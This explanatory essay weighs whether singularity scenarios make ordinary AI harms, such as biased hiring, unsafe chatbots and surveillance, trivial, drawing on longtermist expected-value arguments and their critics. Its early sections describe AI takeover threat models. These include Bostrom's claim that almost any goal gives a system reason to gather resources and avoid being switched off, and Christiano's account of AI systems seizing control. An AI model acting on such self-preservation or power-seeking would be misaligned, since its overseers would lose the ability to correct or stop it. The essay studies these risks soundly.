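# Do singularity scenarios make ordinary ethical concerns about AI trivial?

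## Singularity scenarios and ordinary ethical concerns about AI

Some ethical problems with artificial intelligence come from systems already in use, such as hiring software that marks down women, cameras that track whole populations, and chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. Others would come from machines that nobody has built yet, which would surpass people at almost every mental task and then take control of the world, transform it, or end human life as a side effect. A biased hiring tool can seem like a small problem compared with the end of human control, and some people conclude that it is one. Whether that follows depends partly on the scenarios and partly on what "small" means.

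### The intelligence explosion

The argument behind the scenarios goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on, until human intelligence lay far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often omit this proviso, but the philosopher Vincent Müller includes it in his Stanford Encyclopedia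 of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020). Good also held that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

A machine that beats everyone at everything is, by definition, also better at designing machines, but Good's argument leaves open whether each round of design brings enough improvement to drive the next. Suppose that each generation's gain in ability is *r* times the gain before it. If *r* is 1 or more, the total gain grows without limit. If *r* is less than 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) times the first gain, so with *r* at one half it approaches twice the first gain.

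Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, added the idea of acceleration and popularised the name "singularity". In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and saw four routes to it: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up", links between brain and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human mind. Once such an intelligence drives progress, Vinge reasoned, it will create still more intelligent successors in still less time. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …). Physical limits would end any real series long before that, but the sum shows why the word "singularity" fits, since mathematicians use it for a point at which a quantity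 stops being well defined. Vinge himself emphasised prediction, describing the singularity as the point at which an intelligence explosion changes the world so much that earlier ways of predicting it fail.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on computing power, which had doubled about every two years since 1970. Extending that trend, he predicted supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain by 2010, the copying of minds into computers by 2030, and the singularity by 2045. Spending has since pushed growth above that rate. Müller cites an estimate that the computing power used to train a given AI system grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, where doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise. But processing power is not the same as intelligence, so a forecast of processing power can predict intelligence only if something connects the two.

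David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, addressed that difficulty by stating the argument in terms of intelligence itself. *The Singularity* (2010) argues that people will build machines of human-level intelligence before long, that somewhat more intelligent machines will follow soon afterwards, and that soon after that there will be machines as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning wars, disasters, deliberate prevention or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. The last step also requires a gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence. This is the same condition on *r*, now stated explicitly so that critics can challenge it.

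In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom turned from whether an intelligence explosion would happen to what would follow. He defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which doesn't guarantee that it would behave well. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a system of almost any ability could have almost any aim, even making as many paperclips as possible. On an older view in ethics, which Müller traces to Kant, greater rationality should bring better moral understanding, so anyone who accepts that view has less to fear. Bostrom adds that nearly every aim gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If Bostrom's claims are right, an intelligence explosion would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction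 or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Takeover, remaking and extinction as a side effect

Singularity scenarios share a cause but differ widely in outcome. The best recent definition of a hostile takeover comes from Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, reported at length in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he described a world in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The systems need not hate anybody. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon after it. He regards a bloodless takeover as terrible too, because it would end human self-determination, so a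 takeover can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

In a benevolent remaking, machines do what people want, or what is good for them, far better than people could. They end disease and poverty, and perhaps ageing. Müller observes that optimists such as Kurzweil and pessimists such as Bostrom both have some sympathy for the idea that humanity might survive in another physical form, for example as minds running on computers. Most people would not consider every such future good. Even one they welcomed could bring value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it.

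A superintelligent system could also cause human extinction as a side effect, even if it bore no malice. Müller allows that such systems might end human life "because they do not really care". People have driven many species extinct by turning their habitat into farmland, without wishing to harm them, and a machine that needed land, energy or a different atmosphere for some unrelated purpose could do the same to people.

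As of December 2026, machines already help to design machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures how much research work the company's agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, have taken over. The agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better choice of tasks may explain part of the rise. The agents' skill is uneven. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Christiano told the Toronto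 audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and put the odds at about even if development continues at full speed, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. For the coming year alone, Christiano put the risk of takeover at about 10%, with "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence unless the industry slows, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These are one well-placed researcher's judgements, which Christiano offered as a private citizen.

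### The case that the singularity is a myth

Müller cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia for the view that the singularity is a myth, off the path of actual AI research. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), Floridi grants that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but calls them utterly implausible. He argues that nobody knows how to begin building one. Existing machines process data without understanding it, and they succeed largely because people rearrange the surroundings to suit them. Even if people would be in deep trouble should a superintelligence appear, that gives no reason to expect one.

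Ganascia's *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) disputes the extrapolation. Computing power has grown steadily in the past, but there is no guarantee that it will continue to do so. It is also odd to use an unbroken trend to predict when trends will break. Ganascia also maintained that learning does not make a machine autonomous in the sense of choosing its own ends. Müller also objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which all minds can be ranked. If intelligence is instead a set of abilities, "more intelligent than" may have no single meaning, and some abilities could grow explosively while others stayed the same. The uneven results of OpenAI's agents fit this view fairly well.

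Part of this case is out of date, because Floridi and Ganascia wrote before any machine could do an afternoon's research unaided, and before AI systems produced the hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano gives as a reason for alarm. What such systems can bring about depends little on whether they "understand" anything. A takeover also wouldn't require a machine to choose its ends in Ganascia's demanding sense, since a badly specified goal from its makers would be enough. The doubt about a runaway process has held up better. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simple model above, that would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so a first gain would grow by a further 11 to 25 per cent and stop. Naam argues that ideas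 get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, but also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam, writing in late September, saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica also notes that the estimate of the new pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence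 that the assessors found most informative. Even if the pace did double, that is not yet an explosion, which would require each increase in pace to cause further increases. A single before-and-after comparison cannot establish that. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

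The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the loop will close at all. He argues that handing over tasks is several steps short of automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people. AI does the work that someone can specify as a task, while people do the work in between, which is hard to specify and remains the bottleneck. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), lends this some support. OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities, and that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved human intervention. It also announced that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which means it aims to remove much of the bottleneck Narayanan describes.

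The sceptics have good reasons to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion but much weaker reasons to dismiss the possibility. Müller concludes only that someone who finds the sceptical arguments compelling might still be wrong, and that a danger this large deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely. This leaves open how much discussion it deserves and whose concerns should get less attention as a result.

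### Ordinary concerns

Ordinary concerns are about ethical problems that AI can cause without being superintelligent. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Courts can decide who is right without predicting how intelligent ChatGPT's successors will be.

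Bias is an older but persistent example. Software that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudice in them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists cases in hiring, job advertising and lending. It also describes the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. The software in Uber's experimental vehicle classified the victim first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and braked too late. A more capable system might have avoided that crash. Calling such harms "ordinary" describes their cause, not how bad they are for the people who suffer them. Surveillance, job loss and the use of AI in war are also ordinary concerns, and some of them affect millions of people.

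Scholars could once separate such problems from the singularity by date. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places bias, privacy and autonomous weapons in the early twenty-first century, mass automation from the 2040s, and the singularity from the 2100s. On that timetable the two debates would hardly compete, since each generation could deal with its own problems. If Christiano is even roughly right, both sets of problems fall within a single legislative term, and the same regulators and often the same companies would face them.

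Müller's encyclopedia entry states the contrast most plainly. Nine of its ten themes, among them privacy, manipulation, bias and employment, concern what Müller calls the "small" problems of actual AI and robotics. The tenth is the singularity, with its "big ethics" of existential risk. Müller puts these terms in quotation marks and keeps some distance from the ranking, attributing it to opponents of singularity talk. One opponent is the "atheist", whom Müller represents with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's quip that the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world. Others are the "new nihilists", who see information technology as a way of distracting ourselves from a loss of meaning. Müller writes that both would say we need an ethics for the small problems and have less need of the big ethics. People who call ordinary concerns trivial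 accept the same division but give priority to the big problems.

Size is an ambiguous measure, though. Müller counts something as a genuine problem for ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is, and by that test a dispute over one loan application can be a harder problem than whether extinction would be bad. A problem can also be small for each person but very large in total, or small overall but serious for the family it affects. "Trivial" is also ambiguous, and the claim that singularity scenarios make ordinary concerns trivial has at least three meanings.

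### Outweighed, moot, crowded out

A concern is outweighed if it still matters but matters less than another that competes for the same resources. Suppose a foundation can fund either audits of hiring software or research on controlling superintelligence, and the research would do more good. Biased hiring is then outweighed, but it is not moot, because the audits would have helped real applicants. It need not be crowded out either, since a labour ministry may be funding audits on a larger scale than ever while newspapers follow every case. Deciding whether a concern is outweighed requires moral argument. Forecasts can inform it with estimates of how probable a catastrophe is and how far research would reduce that probability, but they cannot determine how much a small chance of averting extinction should count against an injustice that is certainly happening today. Longtermism, the view that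 effects on the far future are a key moral priority, is one answer to that question.

A concern is moot if future events will remove it, so that acting on it now would achieve nothing. For example, a retraining scheme for clerical workers whose first graduates will look for jobs in 2032 would be pointless if, by 2030, machines did all clerical work and everyone had a comfortable income. This would be true even if no larger cause outweighed the scheme and nothing crowded it out of funding or news coverage. Whether a concern is moot therefore depends on a fairly detailed forecast of when a transformation will come and whether it would remove the particular harm before present action could do any good. Unfair hiring, for instance, would end if AI remade society benevolently or if humans went extinct, but it might continue or get worse under an AI takeover that left people alive.

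A concern is crowded out if it loses attention, money or law-making to another, whatever its real importance. For example, a parliamentary committee might spend its whole session on hearings about superintelligence, because they attract press coverage, and let a bill on chatbots and children lapse. This could happen even if every member privately believed that the bill mattered more and that superintelligence would never arrive. Children's safety would then have been crowded out without being outweighed or made moot. The distraction argument claims that talk of existential risk does crowd out the present harms of AI in practice. Researchers can test this by counting news stories, examining records of grants and bills, and running experiments on what people worry about after reading a warning of catastrophe. Whether extinction would be worse than biased hiring is a separate question. Counting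 headlines can't answer it, and answering it wouldn't explain why the children's bill failed.

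## Do larger stakes outweigh present harms?

The usual case for ranking singularity scenarios above ordinary concerns depends on expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives counts the same as saving five for certain. The case has three premises: the future could hold vast numbers of people, action now can change the chance that it does, and we should do what has the greatest expected value. Together, they imply that even a slight reduction in existential risk does more good than ending almost any present injustice.

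### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumed that about 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star and that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. It could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total wellbeing, should put safety before speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses very little compared with never settling them. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

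In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom first considers a future confined to Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, it can support 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

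Bostrom's more spectacular figure doesn't follow from its inputs. He estimates that if future minds run on computers, there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being correct and supposes that someone reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰). He values that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. But 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰, so the published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error weakens his own case but doesn't change his conclusion. This is a little alarming, because a conclusion that stays the same after an error of that size hardly depends on the inputs.

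The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill rely on less extreme numbers. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they defend the view that effects on the far future, which begins roughly a century from now, are the most important feature of our actions today. They claim that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. For comparison, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

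Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of that risk. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, which excludes both space settlement and digital minds, it does as much good as saving a hundred lives, or 4,000 times what bednets achieve. Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness do less good than bednets on the restricted estimate, so only AI spending supports the argument there. The evidence is also weakest for AI. Greaves and MacAskill can cite costs and detection rates for asteroids, but for AI they acknowledge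 that there is no hard quantitative evidence and rely on expert judgement.

### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the utilitarian framework but disputes the arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he objects that Bostrom multiplies a small change in risk by the whole of a billion-year future, as if escaping one catastrophe secured all the centuries after it. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to get that future, and even a 10⁻⁸ chance of doing so requires the risk of extinction to stay below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. A reduction in risk that looks tiny over the whole future therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

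Other dangers also remain after people have dealt with one. Suppose the risk of extinction is *q* in every century. The chance of surviving the next *n* centuries is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and adding up these chances for every *n* gives an expected (1 − *q*)/*q* further centuries. If *q* is 20 per cent, that is four centuries, so a billion-person Earth has an expected four billion lives ahead of it instead of 10¹⁶. If *q* is 1 per cent, it has about a hundred billion. So the more dangerous someone thinks every century is, the less reason they have to pay for safety in this one, since something else would probably cause extinction soon afterwards.

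Thorstad applies both corrections to a widely cited estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving lives through a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One of their models puts the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a 20 per cent background risk and counting only benefits in the present century raises it to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health programmes.

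His last correction is that estimates such as 10¹⁶ describe how many people the Earth could hold, not how many there are likely to be. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. Thorstad cites a demographic projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. He leaves digital minds out of this calculation.

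Defenders of the original figures reply that risk need not stay constant. If humanity gets through a "time of perils" and the risk then drops permanently to almost nothing, the expected number of future lives is again very large. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that this holds even if the probability of reaching such safety is low. The arithmetic is correct, since a 1 per cent chance of securing 10¹⁶ lives has an expected value of 10¹⁴ lives. But nearly all of that value comes from a single scenario, and nobody has much evidence about how likely it is. Thorstad leaves open whether the future is small, but he shows that its expected size depends almost entirely on whether extinction risk will one day fall close to zero and stay there.

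### Whether anyone can steer the far future

Most effects of an action fade, or become impossible to trace, well before a century has passed. Greaves and MacAskill respond to this problem by looking for "persistent states", which last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. A world ruled by a superintelligence might be another, because such a ruler could copy itself, watch everything and never age. If the world is about to enter one of several such states, actions that influence which one it enters could have effects that last for as long as that state does.

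A harder objection is that nobody knows which actions would make the far future better. Even a shopping trip changes who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Greaves argued in 2016 that the unforeseeable effects of such everyday choices plausibly cancel out, since there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad. Funding AI safety is different because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. The research might prevent a takeover, but it might also make powerful systems easier to sell and so bring them sooner. A donor who can't weigh these possibilities is clueless in a more serious way than the shopper. History isn't encouraging either. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might well have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would never have thought of hastening the scientific revolution.

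Greaves and MacAskill reply that an ignorant person still has to act on some estimate, and that their case holds on any reasonable one. For AI safety work to save only 0.001 lives per $100, well below bednets, one would have to assume that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that a billion dollars would remove only 0.001 per cent of that chance. They are right that this combination is unreasonable, but it assumes that the spending helps at least slightly. A clueless donor, however, worries that it might do harm. Their only answer is that it would be too pessimistic to think the spending at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. They concede that this is contentious, and they list cluelessness and their own cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest parts of their case.

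### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If the numbers are right, should anyone act on a very small chance of a very large good? In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising to repay him in happy days of life. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in ten quadrillion. He values the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion, for an expected profit of nearly a hundred days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* improves the mugger's offer by making the reward the ten quadrillion future people of Bostrom's own Earthbound estimate.

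Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that implies Pascal should pay. It holds that a gamble is better than a certain alternative if the prize is large enough, however small the chance of winning and however good the alternative. Most people find this absurd. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts that the view is counterintuitive but argues that denying it is worse.

One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion lives seems clearly better than saving one life for certain. If the chance is then lowered by the same tiny proportion and the prize raised enormously, the new gamble seems better still. After about fourteen million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion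 has to say that at some step no prize, however large, can make up for losing one millionth of the probability.

Some people would accept that, so Wilkinson adds a stranger argument. If the total value of the world across all time is what matters, that total includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians, and nobody knows exactly how good those were. He proves that, given certain kinds of uncertainty about Egypt, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and sometimes more likely. Someone who rejects the gamble on its own must then accept it because of doubts about Egypt, although nothing they do can affect Egypt. They would also know that they would reject the gamble again if they learned the truth about Egypt, whatever it was. Wilkinson defends this reasoning against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

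These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but it is still just as hard to believe that Pascal should hand his wallet to the mugger. Greaves and MacAskill themselves regard fanaticism as one of the most likely ways their argument could fail.

For a government, though, the odds needn't be tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill think that a billion dollars could lower the risk from AI by ten times that much. An individual donor has far less effect. If $10 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by one in 100 billion. The probability of a catastrophe is different from the probability that a given action prevents it. On Christiano's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of takeover in the coming year, the danger is far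 from remote, but a single donation could still have almost no chance of preventing it.

### Who counts

All the astronomical figures assume that it is good to bring happy people into existence. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't worse off for it. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, on this view, the loss from extinction would be about forty years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He placed this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that preventing extinction would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He added that if people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a benevolent singularity, someone with a person-affecting view has a reason to want technology developed sooner as well as more safely.

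Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI differs from asteroids. A superintelligence that took over might settle the stars with an enormous population, perhaps of digital minds, so safety work would affect how well future beings live as well as whether they exist. The argument then works on many person-affecting views, but it depends on further guesses, including that digital minds can be conscious. It also requires that a life count the same whenever it is lived. Most moral philosophers accept this, but in one survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38 per cent did. If the value of a life fell by 1 per cent for each year of delay, a life saved a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 of a life saved today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount would defeat their argument.

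### The case without future people

A takeover within a few years would kill people who are alive now, including the job applicants and chatbot users whom ordinary concerns are about. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that within a decade we will develop technology we can't be confident of surviving, that is a credible near-term risk and justifies urgent research and precautions. His argument doesn't depend on a theory of the far future.

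Whether this version outweighs present harms depends on how much the precautions achieve. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 10,000 people. The second slightly lowers the probability that AI kills everybody, or about 8.2 billion people. Lowering that probability by one in a million saves 8,200 lives in expectation, which is fewer than the first programme saves, but lowering it by one in 100,000 saves 82,000. The two programmes are equal at about one in 820,000, and no known method can measure the effect of a safety programme that finely.

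Counting future people changes the ranking. The table shows the expected lives saved by the AI programme, first counting only people now alive and then including future people. The middle columns use Thorstad's constant background risk and 8.2 billion new lives for each century that humanity survives. The last column uses Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives for an Earthbound humanity.

| Reduction in risk | People alive now | Adding future people, 20% risk per century | Adding future people, 1% risk per century | Adding 10¹⁶ future lives |
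|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 410,000 | 8.2 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | 41,000 | 820,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | 4,100 | 82,000 | 1 billion |

At one in a million, counting future people reverses the result even on the gloomiest assumption, since 41,000 is more than 10,000. At one in ten million, counting them reverses it only if later centuries are fairly safe. In the last column, the AI programme always wins, by at least 100,000 to one. The comparison somewhat favours the AI programme because it ignores the descendants of the 10,000 people whom the other programme would save.

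At actual costs, the comparison between reducing AI risk and saving lives today is closer than longtermists usually suggest. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which would save 82,000 expected lives among people now alive. Spent on bednets at $4,000 a life, the same sum would save 250,000, about three times as many, if future people are not counted. But their cautious estimate assumes only a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Christiano puts the risk of AI takeover at 10 per cent. Even if only one takeover in ten killed everybody, reducing that risk by the same proportion would save 820,000 expected lives, more than three times as many as the bednets.

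That result still depends on the guess that $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the danger. Greaves and MacAskill made that guess in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* objects that AI risk is no longer neglected, since companies, governments and universities all work on it. If so, others are more likely to have funded the most useful work already, and the next billion would probably achieve less, even if the risk is as large as before.

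### Rights and small benefits

Even where the calculation favours the AI programme, a government may not be free to act on it. On many moral theories, rights limit what anyone may do for the greater good, and people may give some priority to their own lives and families. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such limits matter less as the stakes rise. In their view, one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the action violates no serious right and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. They say this wouldn't justify atrocities. In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects the broader principle that high stakes make rights and personal freedoms insignificant by comparison. Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious principle is hard to fault for a donor choosing between charities, but it doesn't justify a company in keeping discriminatory software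 because the savings pay for safety research, since that would violate the applicants' rights.

One can also object to adding up small benefits at all. On some views, no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death, because no single sufferer has a complaint as strong as the dying person's. In the worked example, the AI programme that saves 82,000 expected lives gives each of 8.2 billion people an extra one-in-100,000 chance of survival. The other programme saves 10,000 people who would certainly die without it. Someone who compares claims one person at a time should therefore save the 10,000, even though the example counts only people who are already alive.

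Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also excuse a Briton in the Second World War from fighting, or a citizen from voting, because one person's contribution gives any other individual only a tiny benefit. They admit in a footnote that neither case involves letting identified people die, whereas the example does. A better reply is that if the catastrophe comes and the programme would have stopped it, 8.2 billion people each lose their lives, and none of their complaints is small. The strength of their claims therefore depends on whether one judges before or after the outcome is known, and philosophers who oppose adding up small benefits disagree about which is right.

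### High stakes and a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly make a more modest claim, which survives most of these objections. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), they argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They take this rule from safety engineering and use it to answer a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a failure risk of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

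That accident killed seven people, and an AI catastrophe could kill billions, so Price and Connelly look for a stricter standard. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and they suggest this rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Even that limit is generous, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 expected deaths.

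Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, develops the rule into a claim about the burden of proof. Criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that, in the same way, people who want to set a catastrophic risk aside should have to prove more than people who want to keep discussing it. He grants that the rule could lead to Pascal's mugging if people applied it to every imaginable disaster, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The argument works against anyone who dismisses singularity scenarios as science fiction, including sceptics who call a superintelligence logically possible but utterly implausible.

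Under a low probability threshold, a government must not ignore the danger, but the threshold doesn't determine how the risk ranks against others, how much to spend on it, or what to give up. Harms that are already happening meet any such threshold, because their probability is 100 per cent. Price and Connelly themselves think it absurd to suppose that people can't worry about two things at once.

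### A lesser duty is still a duty

If every step of the expected-value argument succeeded, ordinary concerns would be outweighed, but they still wouldn't be trivial. Greaves and MacAskill describe their claims as purely comparative and deny that the good available in the near future is small in any absolute sense. Bostrom likewise calls his advice to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends. A surgeon is right to stop one patient's haemorrhage before treating another's broken arm, but still has a duty to treat the arm.

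Strong longtermism also applies to fewer decisions than its name suggests. Greaves and MacAskill defend it for people and societies deciding how to spend unrestricted money, and for people choosing careers. They think it might extend to policy within a particular field, but that this is far from obvious. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case covers a small set of risks and choices, at present levels of spending. A judge hearing the states' lawsuits against OpenAI can't decide to fund safety research instead. An employer whose software penalizes women owes them fair treatment, however much good someone else is doing for the far future.

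In the worked example, a government that picks the AI programme lets 10,000 people die for a one in 100,000 chance of saving anyone. That choice may be correct, but the government still has every reason to regret those deaths and to fund the other programme as soon as it can afford to.

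## Would a transformed world make today's problems moot?

A government that postpones a programme until it can afford it assumes that the programme will still be needed then. Singularity scenarios give three reasons to doubt that assumption, and someone could conclude from any of them that an ordinary concern is moot. Superintelligent machines might kill everybody, which would leave nobody to treat unfairly. They might solve the problems that people struggle with today. Or they might change the world so unpredictably that nobody can say whether anything done now will make a difference.

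Hardly anyone defends that conclusion outright, but prominent people have supplied a premise for each version. The first comes from Bostrom, who warns about extinction but wants people to prevent it. The claim about unpredictability goes back to Vinge and Kurzweil. The promise to solve everything now comes mostly from people who run AI companies.

### Promises to solve everything

In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Three thousand days from then is in December 2032. In the same essay, which Capital Brief quotes, Altman predicted that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would come incrementally but "eventually become commonplace".

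Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). That period begins only once there is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects the idea that such machines would transform the world within days, because cells take time to grow, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and some systems are too chaotic to predict.

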